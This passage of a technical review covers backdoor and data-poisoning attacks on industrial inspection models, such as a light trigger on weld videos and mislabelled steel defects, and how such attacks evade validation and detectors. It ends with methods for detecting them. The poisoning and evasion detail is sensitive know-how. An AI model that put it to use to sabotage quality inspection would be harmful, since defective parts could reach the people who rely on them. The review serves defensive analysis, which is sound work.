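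The training set came from two videos of sound welds and ten of welds that cracked. For the wrong-label attack, Huo and colleagues added the light to one of the ten videos of welds that cracked and labelled the frames showing cracks as sound. For the clean-label attack, they added the light to one of the two videos of sound welds. This had little success until they also changed the contrast of the lit frames, which made the normal features harder to learn.

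| Labels on the poisoned frames | Share poisoned | Accuracy on clean frames | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5% of cracked frames | 99.1% | 58.3% |
| Wrong | 10% of cracked frames | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Correct | 10% of sound frames | 98.4% | 62.9% |
| Correct | 30% of sound frames | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| Correct | 50% of sound frames | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Correct | 70% of sound frames | 92.2% | 100% |

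In separate tests that varied the size and position of the light, the highest wrong-label rate was 94.3%, with 98.9% accuracy on clean frames.

The poisoning rate of the main clean-label attack is 40% in one of the paper's tables and 50% in another. Both may be right if one is a share of all frames and the other a share of sound frames. A cracked video has about 200 frames that show the crack, and a whole video has nearly 4,000 frames. If the training set used only the cracked part of each cracked video, it held about 2,000 cracked frames and 8,000 sound ones. One sound video is then half of the sound frames but 40% of all frames. By the same count, the wrong-label attack changed 10% of the cracked frames, or 2% of the total. It mislabelled about 200 frames, a quarter of a second of video, while the clean-label attack poisoned nearly 4,000.

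The attack delayed the alarm without silencing it completely. On one clean video, the model with the wrong-label backdoor first reported a crack at frame 1,532. With the light added, it did so at frame 1,654, which is 122 frames later. At the welding speed used, this corresponds to

$$\frac{122}{778}\ \text{s} \times \frac{1000\ \text{mm}}{60\ \text{s}} \approx 2.6\ \text{mm of seam}$$

The clean-label backdoor delayed the alarm by 132 frames, or 2.8 mm. A crack in these videos lasts about 200 frames, so the crack was more than half over before the alarm came. This delay might make no difference if a plant scraps any seam with an alarm on it. It would matter more if the alarm is supposed to stop the laser immediately, or if the crack is short enough to end before the alarm.

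The test set was small. Nearly all the success rates in the paper are whole-number fractions of 175, which suggests 175 cracked frames, perhaps from a single video in which neighbouring frames look almost the same. The results also depend heavily on the light's size and position. Shrinking its radius from 20 pixels to 18 cut the clean-label success rate from 95% to 53%, and moving it from the centre to a corner cut the wrong-label success rate from 94% to between 46% and 67%.

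Huo and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model misses cracks under the same light, and a bright spot in the middle of the frame could hide some cracks without any backdoor. Poisoning clearly adds to the effect, because doubling the share of mislabelled frames raised the attack's success rate from 58% to 99%.

### Simulated light and real light

Huo and colleagues added the light digitally in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show that a real lamp would work. Evidence from other kinds of image is mixed. In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) poisoned traffic sign classifiers with digital laser spots, then shone real laser pointers at real signs. The attack succeeded in 90.5% to 95.3% of cases, depending on the colour and shape of the spot.

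Dao and colleagues had much less success with sunglasses when they pasted a digital image of the glasses onto mislabelled training pictures and trained the whole network. Real sunglasses then set off the backdoor only 17% of the time, compared with 99.5% when the training pictures showed people actually wearing the glasses.

A laser spot is easy to simulate realistically, but sunglasses are harder because their appearance changes with the lighting and the angle of the head. A lamp above a weld is probably harder to simulate than a laser spot but easier than sunglasses. Because the camera is fixed, the lamp's spot would stay in the same place in the image, but light reflected from hot metal is less even than the simulated spot. An attacker who can alter the camera's data link could avoid this problem by adding the simulated light directly to the image.

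### Steel surfaces and the value of labels

*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing*, presented at an IEEE conference on artificial intelligence in May 2026, also compares corrupted labels with corrupted images. The researchers trained a popular object detector on industrial images of steel and tried to make it misjudge how critical or how large a defect was, or miss it altogether.

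Corrupted labels could seriously distort the model's judgement of defect size and criticality even when they affected less than 12% of the training data. Altered images had little effect even when they made up more than half of a class. The paper's summary doesn't list missed defects among the serious effects of label poisoning. A plant could still ship bad steel, because a deep crack reported as a small surface mark may fall within the permitted limits.

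An attacker who can edit the training labels can teach the model to treat defects as harmless by changing their class, to underestimate their size by shrinking the boxes around them, or to ignore them by deleting the boxes. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) combined deleted boxes with a trigger and noted that people often forget to mark some objects, so a missing box looks like an ordinary mistake.

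Altering images may be a weak attack here partly because the model is an object detector. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military images, warns that attacks designed for classifiers may not carry over directly to object detection, which is more complex. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that existing backdoor attacks on object detectors sometimes failed even at substantially higher poisoning rates. Its own attack also changes the training loss, which requires far more access than adding images to a dataset.

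An attacker who can change only labels may also be able to plant a backdoor. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, by falsifying labels without altering any training images. Some unaltered pictures could then trigger the backdoor. In a factory, a dishonest labeller might mark defective parts as good whenever a certain reflection appears, and a later check for altered images would find none.

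### Poisoning a model that several factories share

Factories can use *federated learning* to train a model together without seeing each other's images or labels. Each factory trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them.

In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) attacked this arrangement using pictures of steel defects, power-line faults and material textures. They trained a network to generate pictures that resemble one class but carry the label of another. The attack uses no trigger and aims to make the model misclassify every picture of the chosen class. When the attacker controlled 40% of the participants and those participants trained only on the generated pictures, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on average, and overall accuracy fell from 94.0% to 85.1%.

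Forty per cent is a large share, and a dishonest supplier in a group of twenty would control only 5%. In tests on the power-line images, the attack weakened as the attacker's share fell. All six steel classes are also defects, so that part of the test shows one defect being mistaken for another, not a defective part passing as good.

### Correct labels with fewer images

The welding and steel results could suggest that an attacker who can't change labels needs to alter a huge number of images. Dao and colleagues found a way to manage with very few. They calculated small pixel changes for correctly labelled pictures, so that training on those pictures would affect the model in the same way as training on mislabelled pictures with the trigger. One version compares the two gradients and minimises

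$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{correct}} \cdot g_{\text{wrong}}}{\lVert g_{\text{correct}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{wrong}} \rVert}$$

This value is 0 when the two sets of pictures push the model's parameters in the same direction. The trigger never has to appear in the training set. With 30 altered face pictures, 0.29% of the data, real sunglasses set off the backdoor 99% of the time. In a harder test with animals, a tennis ball set it off 75% of the time after 27 pictures were altered.

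The attacker must have pictures of the trigger and know what type of network the victim will use. When Dao and colleagues designed the changes for one network and tried them on a different type, the success rate fell from 81.5% to 0.4%. When they designed the changes for four types at once, the success rate was between 87% and 94% on three of the four. Factories often start from a few well-known public networks, so the right one may not be hard to guess.

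The steel study's weak result for altered images therefore applies only to the alterations tested, and more carefully calculated ones might work better. No experiment appears to have tested this method on pictures of manufactured parts.

### Backdoors in anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector usually has no defect labels for an attacker to change. DeepSAD is a partial exception, because it learns from many unlabelled pictures, most or all of them normal, plus a few labelled examples of both normal and abnormal ones. It turns each picture *x* into a feature vector *φ(x)* and measures the squared distance to a centre *c*:

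$$s(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2$$

Training pulls normal pictures towards a centre and pushes known anomalies away from it. A picture fails if its score is above a threshold. In *BadSAD*, Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024) planted a backdoor in this kind of model by adding white squares to the four corners of some normal pictures, which kept their correct labels.

The squares alone had limited effect because DeepSAD pushes anomalies too far from normal pictures for a trigger to bring them all the way back. Cheng and colleagues therefore also changed the training loss. Their version keeps anomalies at a moderate distance, moves pictures with the trigger close to normal ones, and gathers the triggered pictures and the anomalies into two tight clusters. An anomaly without the trigger is still detected, but adding the trigger moves it inside the threshold.

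The tests of the attack used handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), treating one class as normal and the rest as abnormal. The table gives the average AUROC on clean pictures, then the share of anomalies with the trigger that the model accepted as normal.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0.976, 0% | 0.774, 27% | 0.941, 2% |
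| Trigger with correct labels | 0.980, 4% | 0.777, 55% | 0.934, 19% |
| Trigger with wrong labels | 0.985, 85% | 0.724, 71% | 0.942, 80% |
| Trigger with correct labels and a changed loss (BadSAD) | 0.962, 97% | 0.675, 87% | 0.910, 93% |

An attacker who can only add files to the training set would get the results in the second row. To get those in the last row, the attacker must control the whole training process, as a dishonest contractor could. Wrong labels produced most of the same effect with ordinary training, which is consistent with the welding and steel results. The CIFAR-10 figures overstate the effect of poisoning, because even the unpoisoned model accepted 27% of the anomalies containing the trigger.

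None of these pictures shows a manufactured part under inspection. Telling a shoe from a shirt is also a different task from finding a hairline scratch on one of two otherwise identical shoes. Cheng and colleagues say they poisoned a small portion of the normal pictures but don't give the number, so their results can't show how much poisoned data this attack needs.

In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) gave the attacker less power over training but access to 10% of the data. They attacked classifiers that treat a picture as abnormal when the model has low confidence in every class. One set of faint triggers made abnormal pictures look normal. To train the model to respond this way, they distorted normal pictures to resemble anomalies, added a trigger and kept their labels. A second set made normal pictures look abnormal. For these, they added several copies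 of each picture with the trigger, each with a different label, which taught the model to have low confidence when the trigger was present.

The poisoned models still had an AUROC of 0.841 on ordinary street scenes and 0.979 on ordinary faces. With the triggers added, the AUROC fell to 0.023 and 0.027. As with the evasion results, these figures don't measure the share of anomalies that would be missed.

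PatchCore should resist a simple version of these attacks. If an attacker added white squares to the corners of its training images, later squares would look normal to it, but a scratch elsewhere would still stand out. To make it miss the scratch, the attacker would need to hide defective parts among the good examples or supply a feature network that already contains a backdoor.

### What validation on clean images would miss

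A plant normally tests a model on pictures held out of training before using it. If those pictures don't contain the trigger, a successful backdoor barely changes the test result. The main welding attacks lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which an ordinary change in training could easily do. Only the clean-label attack on 70% of the sound frames caused an obvious drop.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model finds rare defects. Only about 200 of nearly 4,000 frames in a cracked welding video show the crack, so a model that never raised an alarm would still be right on about 95% of them. A plant should measure the share of real defects the model finds for each defect type. This would probably expose the federated attack, since the model misclassifies most pictures of one class even without a trigger. It could also expose the mistakes about size and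 criticality in the steel study.

These checks need trustworthy labels. If the same dishonest labeller prepares both the training and the validation pictures, the model's mistakes will match the false labels and count as correct answers. Someone from outside the labelling firm would have to reinspect at least some of the parts.

BadSAD lowered the AUROC by 0.014 on digits and by about 0.1 on CIFAR-10. A customer could notice the larger drop only by comparing the model with one trained on the same data without the attack. A customer who has outsourced the whole job is unlikely to have such a model and might conclude that the products are hard to inspect.

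A more useful test for the welding backdoor would be to shine lamps on welds with known cracks and see whether the alarm still goes off. This is worth doing even if nobody has attacked the model, since a stray lamp could cause missed cracks. The test would reveal a backdoor only if the testers happened to try a light similar to the attacker's, and they would have no reason to try a grey dot or four white squares.

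## How can an altered image be recognised before the inspection model acts on it?

A factory can place an attack detector between the camera and the inspection model to check each picture and pass on only those that look untampered. When the detector flags a picture, the line can photograph the part again or set it aside for a person to check. Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Beats Machine*, call this arrangement a two-layered deployment.

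Detecting altered images leaves the inspection model unchanged, so the model avoids the drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures seen in hardened models such as PatchGuard. An alarm also warns the plant that somebody may have broken in, which a hardened model would not do even if it resisted the attack.

A successful attack has to get past both layers:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model fooled}) \times P(\text{not flagged} \mid \text{model fooled})$$

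The share of altered pictures that an attack detector flags isn't enough to work out how many defective parts would get through, because some altered pictures wouldn't fool the inspection model anyway. Suppose an attacker alters 100 pictures of defective parts, of which 60 would fool the model, and the detector flags 90 of the 100. The number of defective parts that pass could be anywhere from zero, if the ten missed pictures are all failed attempts, to ten, if they are all among the 60.

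The arrangement protects only against changes made before the check. An intruder who controls the industrial server could alter the image afterwards or switch off the attack detector.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, divide attack detectors into those trained on examples of attacks and those trained only on ordinary pictures. They compared eight detectors on four public collections of pictures of handwritten digits, house numbers, and everyday objects and animals. Only a few studies have tested attack detectors on pictures of manufactured parts.

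### Twice as many classes

Anastasiou and colleagues trained an attack detector on examples of attacks. Their *discriminator* is a convolutional network that classifies the product and detects tampering at the same time. If the inspection task has *N* classes, the discriminator has 2*N*, because each class has an attacked and an unattacked version. The Philips logo task has three classes, so its discriminator has six. A simpler version has only two classes, attacked and unattacked.

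Anastasiou and colleagues ran ten attacks against an ordinary classifier, using both Philips collections (592 shaver parts and 3,564 logos). They trained the discriminator on the original and altered pictures. Most of the attacks follow the model's gradients, as FGSM and PGD do. One of the others, Square Attack, changes square areas at random positions and needs no access to the model's internals. Another shifts the whole picture and rotates it by up to 30 degrees.

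The paper shows the discriminator's accuracy only in charts. Its text describes performance on the shaver parts as high and gives PGD as an example of an attack that the discriminator can recognise. The paper contradicts itself on the faintest attacks, NewtonFool and the Carlini attacks, which search for very small changes. It first reports that they had no notable impact on the logo results, then calls their impact high and adds that accuracy did not recover. Perhaps these attacks changed the images too little for the discriminator to detect but also too little to fool the classifier, in which case missing them would do no harm.

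Even exact accuracies would be hard to interpret. About 76% of the logo pictures show good prints, so a discriminator that detected every attack but classified every print as good would be 76% accurate, while one that classified every print correctly but never detected an attack would be 50% accurate. A plant would need to know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and the text gives neither.

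The attacks were also unusually strong. PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 76 of the 255 levels), nearly ten times the limit in the PatchGuard tests. The listed limit for FGSM was 1.0, enough to turn a black pixel white, although Anastasiou and colleagues describe the attack's visible effect as slight. A logo rotated by 30 degrees would look strange on a line with a fixed camera.

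The preparation of the logo pictures may have made detection even easier. Anastasiou and colleagues ran the attacks after applying Otsu's method, which picks a brightness threshold and turns every pixel black or white. If the prepared pictures contained only black and white, a PGD attack would have added greys that no untampered picture had, and a program could have detected the attack by checking for grey pixels. A real intruder on the camera's data link would alter the picture before thresholding, which would then turn most of the greys back into black or white. This would weaken the attack but also remove this obvious trace.

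The results don't show that the discriminator can detect an attack it wasn't trained on, because each experiment trained and tested it on altered pictures from a single attack. A network trained on PGD's noise may learn to recognise only that noise. A fairer test would train the discriminator on nine of the attacks and test it on the tenth. Anastasiou and colleagues had already produced all the pictures needed for this test.

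### Sorting shaver pictures into groups

The clustering study by Rožanec and colleagues looked for a method that might also work on new attacks. It used 1,194 pictures of the shaver part, some of them altered with PGD and the rest untouched. The researchers described each picture in three ways:

- an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a late layer of a standard pretrained network;
- a histogram, which counts how many pixels have each brightness value;
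- the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the picture and a plain white image.

SSIM normally measures how much two pictures resemble each other. For a picture *x* and a reference *w*, its usual formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,w)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_w+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_w^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xw}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_w^2+c_2}$$

where *μ* is average brightness, *σ²* is the variance of the brightness, *σ_xw* measures how far the two pictures vary together, and the constants *c* prevent division by zero. Programs usually compute this for small areas and average the results. A white image doesn't vary at all, so the second fraction shrinks to

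$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_x^2+c_2}$$

This score effectively measures noise. With the usual constant of about 58.5, a smooth area whose brightness has a standard deviation of 2 levels scores 0.94. Random noise of 2 levels up or down lowers that to 0.88, noise of 8 levels to 0.46, and noise of 30 levels to 0.06. Heavy tampering is therefore easy to detect from the score, but faint tampering could pass for a slightly rougher surface.

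The researchers tried four ways of separating the pictures. Logistic regression and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, learn from labelled examples. K-means and DBSCAN work without labels. K-means sorts the pictures around two centres, while DBSCAN doesn't need to know the number of groups. It builds groups around pictures that have at least ten neighbours within a distance of 0.3, and treats any picture left outside them as noise.

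For the first three methods, the study reports *discriminative power*, defined as

$$DP = 2\,\lvert 0.5-\mathrm{AUROC}\rvert$$

A value of 0 means separation no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. For DBSCAN, it reports several measures, including the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groups match the true division and about 0 when they match no better than chance. The table gives the results for uncropped pictures.

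| Description of the picture | K-means, DP | Logistic regression, DP | CatBoost, DP | DBSCAN, adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.000 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| SSIM with a white image | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.998 |
| Histogram | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.902 |

Rožanec and colleagues considered DBSCAN with SSIM the most promising combination. It misplaced at most one picture, and none when they used only a vertical strip of each.

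### Why the K-means result looks wrong

K-means scored a perfect 1 in all nine tests, covering three descriptions of the picture and three ways of cropping it. Logistic regression never scored above 0.023. This is very hard to explain, because both methods draw the same kind of boundary. K-means assigns a picture *x* to the nearer of two centres, and the condition for choosing the first centre simplifies to

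$$2(c_2-c_1)\cdot x < \lVert c_2\rVert^2-\lVert c_1\rVert^2$$

K-means separates the pictures with a flat boundary, which is a single cut-off if each picture is described by one number, a straight line if by two, and a plane if by three. Logistic regression also draws a flat boundary, but uses the labels to place it. If K-means can separate the pictures perfectly, logistic regression should therefore do almost as well.

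The SSIM results show the conflict more clearly because SSIM gives one number per picture. DBSCAN split these numbers into two separate groups, one for each kind of picture. A single cut-off between the groups would tell the two kinds apart, yet logistic regression's score of 0.018 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.509 or 0.491, which is close to chance.

A fault in the procedure seems more likely than a real difference between the methods. The labels may have been matched to the wrong pictures when the researchers trained the two methods that use them. The scale may instead be reversed, with 1 meaning chance. Logistic regression and CatBoost would then be nearly perfect, as DBSCAN's result would suggest, but K-means would have scored exactly at chance nine times, which would also be odd. The paper doesn't give enough detail to determine the cause.

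The histogram results may also be useful, although Rožanec and colleagues dismissed them because DBSCAN found only one group. The algorithm put about half of the pictures in that group and labelled the other half noise, and the high adjusted Rand index shows that this division nearly matched the true one. If half of the pictures were attacked, only about 1% to 2.5% were misclassified. Perhaps the untouched pictures resembled one another while the attacked ones were scattered. A detector that flags everything outside the normal group could work well.

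None of this shows that the method would catch a careful attacker. Rožanec and colleagues acknowledge that a person could easily see the difference between the attacked and untouched pictures, and they leave open whether SSIM would detect a fainter attack. They also ran DBSCAN on all the pictures at once, with no separate set for testing. On a production line, pictures arrive one at a time, and somebody has to decide in advance which scores are suspicious. If an attacker altered only five pictures, there wouldn't be enough to form a group, and DBSCAN would probably label them as noise, along with any unusual but unaltered pictures.

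### A filter for circuit board pictures

In *SHIELD-PCB*, a 2024 conference paper, Ghosh, Roy and colleagues also avoided training their attack detector on attacks. Their system uses a small convolutional network to sort pictures of circuit board components, such as capacitors and resistors, into 20 types. The network doesn't judge whether a component is defective, but a plant could use one like it to detect the wrong component on a board.

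The filter is an *isolation forest*, trained on feature vectors from untampered pictures. It consists of many decision trees that split the data at random values until each item stands alone. An unusual item tends to need fewer splits, so a standard way to score it is

$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

Here *h̄* is the average number of splits needed to isolate an image, and *c(n)* is the number expected for a tree built from *n* images. With 256 images per tree, *c* is about 10.2. An image that needs the expected number of splits scores 0.5, while one isolated after an average of four splits scores 0.76. Higher scores indicate more unusual images, and the system discards those that score too high.

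In principle, this filter could catch an attack nobody has seen before, but it could also discard pictures of a new board design or a board under different lighting. Ghosh and colleagues name variation between boards as one of the main challenges for the filter.

The paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the filter catches attacks at all. The paper reports that the network classified most types of component accurately after filtering, but the network had also had adversarial training, so the filter may have contributed little. Discarding difficult but genuine pictures would also raise the accuracy. The researchers describe making the altered pictures from the training set, and they don't report how many the test set contained. They used only one attack, FGSM, and describe the filter as being in its early stages.

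### Asking the model twice

Another approach needs no training. The program gives the inspection model two versions of the same picture, the original and a copy that it has smoothed, compressed or otherwise simplified. The model should give similar answers to both if nobody has tampered with the picture. An attacker's alteration is often delicate, so simplifying the picture may destroy it and change the answer. One common measure of the disagreement is

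$$d(x)=\lVert f(x)-f(T(x))\rVert_1$$

where *f* gives the model's probability for each class, *T* simplifies the picture, and the double bars mean adding up the absolute differences. Suppose an attacker has altered the picture of a double print, and the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being good and 0.1 of being a double print. After smoothing, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The disagreement is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. An ordinary picture whose probabilities move from 0.97 and 0.03 to 0.95 and 0.05 has a disagreement of only 0.04, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two.

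One way to detect an altered image is to remove noise from it and look for inconsistent predictions. Aldahdooh and colleagues list this as an established family of attack detectors, and *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method Based on Frequency Domain Reconstruction* describes the same idea. There appears to be no published test of this method on pictures of products. Researchers have used smoothing and compression on such pictures only to repair them.

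The repair results from the STAR project's soother test still give some idea of how well a comparison would work. Smoothing and compression worked against DeepFool but not against FGSM or PGD. With DeepFool, the model must usually have given different answers for the attacked picture and its simplified copy, so comparing them would have exposed the attack. With FGSM and PGD, the model may have given the same wrong answer for both, in which case comparing the answers would have missed the attack. A sharp change in the model's confidence could still have revealed it, but the project didn't report whether this happened.

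Detection depends heavily on the settings. Anastasiou and colleagues set feature squeezing, one of the treatments they tried, to 8 bits, or 256 brightness levels, which an ordinary camera picture already has. A copy made with this setting would be almost identical to the original, so comparing the two would detect almost nothing.

Smoothing also causes a problem in inspection that it doesn't cause with everyday photographs, because it may remove a small defect such as a scratch. If a scratch is one pixel wide and 90 levels brighter than its surroundings, averaging each pixel over a three-by-three square reduces the difference to 30. The model might then reject the original and accept the smoothed copy, and the attack detector would report tampering where there is only a real defect. A plant would need to measure the false-alarm rate separately for good parts and for parts with small flaws.

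### Asking two models

Instead of changing the picture, a plant could compare the answers of two different models. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on street scenes. One model draws a box around each object, and the other traces each object's outline. Two findings match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently, for example by 50%. The program divides the number of matches by the number of objects each model found, which gives two shares, and combines them:

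$$C=\frac{2\,C_{\text{box}}\,C_{\text{outline}}}{C_{\text{box}}+C_{\text{outline}}}$$

If the first model finds ten objects, the second finds eight, and six objects match, the matching shares are 0.6 and 0.75, respectively, and the score is 0.67. A low score suggests tampering.

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with 40 steps of PGD at a limit of 16/255, targeting one model at a time. All 30 pairs of models detected the attacks with an AUROC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar designs. An attack on one model in such a pair usually harmed the other too, but the two reported different objects in different places. Detection relies only on disagreement between the models, so it can work even when both are wrong. Fainter attacks produced less disagreement and were harder to detect.

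This method would have far fewer findings to compare in a factory picture. A street scene may contain dozens of cars, signs and people, while a steel sheet may have one scratch or none. With a single scratch, the score is 1 if the models agree and 0 if one of them misses it. Even without an attack, two models could easily disagree about a faint scratch, and the score would be the same as in an attack. If an attacker hid the scratch from both models, there would be no findings to compare.

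### Checking the transparency channel

The only recent attack detector with published error rates on inspection pictures compares two views of one file. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, address the transparency-channel attack. They have refined the check that *An Integrated and Robust Vision System* proposed for threaded parts. The program works out the picture that the model receives and the picture that a person would see on a white background, then calculates

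$$s=(1-\text{overlap})+\text{MSE}$$

The overlap is the shared area of the two pictures' brightness histograms, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two pictures' pixels. One attacked screw picture had an overlap of 0.011 and an MSE of 0.125, which gives a score of 1.11, compared with a threshold of 0.406.

The AUROC was 0.998 on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked pictures. At the chosen threshold, the program missed 4.6% of the attacked pictures and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the clean ones. Jiang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that they caught every attack without a false alarm, apparently in a smaller trial. They also measured the difference between the two views in attacked pictures of welds, circuit boards and cracked steel. By their formula, all three would score about 1 or more, far above the threshold, but they don't report detection rates for them.

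The 32 false alarms are puzzling because a picture with no transparency has two identical views, so the overlap is 1, the MSE is 0 and the score is exactly 0. Those clean pictures must have contained some transparency, unless the program or the figures contain an error. On a real line, the simpler rule of rejecting any file with transparency should avoid both false alarms and missed attacks.

This check does not protect against FGSM and PGD, the attacks described earlier. They normally change only the colour values and leave the picture opaque, so the formula gives them a score of 0 however badly they mislead the model. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System* also tested a distortion of the colour channels, which cut the share of real defects the model found from 0.794 to 0.373. The study suggests detecting this distortion by looking for abnormal colour histograms, but leaves testing the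 idea to future work.

The same study also proposes a check that would raise an alarm or pause the system if the inspection model's results showed a sudden change in the number of defects or an unusual cluster of one type. This could reveal a long series of altered pictures, including old pictures of good parts that an attacker replays, even if each one looked normal. The check would work poorly against someone who wanted to get only a few defective parts through, and the study reports no test of it.

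## How can poisoned images, wrong labels or a planted backdoor be found?

An attack detector at the camera offers little protection against a backdoor, because the trigger may be on the part itself and the picture unaltered. The plant has to look for the poisoning in its stored training images or in the finished model. The best-known methods for doing this were developed for classifiers trained on labelled data and don't carry over directly to anomaly detectors such as PatchCore. The main studies used pictures of digits, traffic signs, clothes, faces, everyday objects and chest X-rays, so the methods' performance on manufactured parts has to be inferred.

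### Splitting each class in two

A backdoored model can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. It accepts a sound weld because the seam looks intact, and a cracked weld with the attacker's light on it because of the light. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use this difference to find poisoned images. Activation clustering has five steps:

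1. Train the model on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training picture through the model and record the feature vector from the last hidden layer, just before the final decision.
3. Take all the pictures with one label and compress each vector to about ten numbers.
4. Sort these pictures into two groups with k-means.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned, then repeat for the next label.

The fifth step is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even from a clean class. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes often split roughly in half, though some split 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poisoned pictures split 85 to 15. A slower check removes one group, retrains the model without it, and has the new model classify the removed pictures. The program then calculates

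$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{pictures given their original label}}{\text{pictures given the most common other label}}$$

A score below 1 suggests poisoning. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13, and clean groups scored at least 3.5. Chen and colleagues considered this score the best automatic check.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of handwritten digit images as poisoned or clean. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation depends on what the model has learned.

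Natural groups within a class are a concern in inspection, where "good" may cover several product variants or lighting conditions. Chen and colleagues tested a similar case by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and by poisoning a class that contained many different warning signs. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher. They argue that a model does not have to learn differences between pictures that share a label, but must still distinguish the poisoned pictures' original class from the target class.

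### Scoring pictures along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each picture instead of sorting pictures into groups. For each class, they subtract the average feature vector *r̄* from every picture's vector *r* and find the direction *v* along which the results vary most. Picture *i* then gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

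If the poisoned pictures lie far from the rest, they cause much of the variation, so *v* points towards them and they score highly. The user supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures. The program removes 1.5 times that number of pictures from every class, then retrains the model.

On CIFAR-10, this method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned pictures in most tests. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets.

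In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), one reviewer objected that the paper had not tested whether harmless outliers would mislead its detection method. This matters in a factory, where the most unusual images may show rare defects that the model needs to learn.

More carefully designed poison can also escape detection. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on a class of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and let it pick out 135. In most tests, none of those 135 were poisoned, because the poisoned pictures' features were too close to those of the clean ones.

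### What share of the class is poisoned?

Researchers usually state the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, but both methods examine one class at a time. If the attacker relabels a share *p* of the whole set as a class that originally made up a share *q*, the poisoned share of that class becomes

$$\frac{p}{q+p}$$

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) uses this formula to interpret tests on CIFAR-10 and a two-class set of small chest X-rays. In the X-ray test, Tamang added a white square to images showing pneumonia and labelled them normal, much as an attacker might label defective parts as good.

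| Images | Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Poisoned images found by clustering | AUROC of spectral scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

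Both methods failed in the last row, even though the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Tamang's program flags a group only if it makes up 35% or less of its class, which probably explains why clustering flagged nothing. He doesn't explain why the spectral scores failed, but the formula for the score suggests a reason. When half of a class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned pictures. The two groups then differ from the average only in direction, which is lost when the distance is squared.

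The X-ray result at 4% is encouraging for inspection, but *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) reports that activation clustering failed on digits when less than 10% of the class was poisoned. The paper attributes this to k-means, which handles groups of very unequal size badly.

Clean data can also cause false alarms. Tamang's clustering flagged none of the clean X-rays, but in two of five training runs it flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The runs differed only in their random starting point.

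### A weld dataset with 2% wrong labels

This example is a calculation based on the welding attack by Huo and colleagues, not an experiment. As estimated earlier, the data contain about 8,000 sound frames and 2,000 cracked ones. If 200 of the cracked frames are lit and labelled as sound, they make up 2% of the data but 2.4% of the sound class.

The sound class now contains 4,000 frames from each of the two sound videos and 200 poisoned frames, but k-means can form only two groups. It looks for the split that most reduces the spread within the groups. Separating *n₁* pictures from *n₂* others, with their centres a distance *d* apart, reduces the total squared spread by

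$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,d^2$$

The factor in front of *d²* is about 195 for separating the poisoned frames and about 2,050 for separating the two videos. K-means would therefore isolate the poisoned frames only if their distance from the sound frames were more than about 3.2 times the distance between the two videos. Spectral scores have the same limitation, since the same ratio determines which difference dominates the direction of greatest variation.

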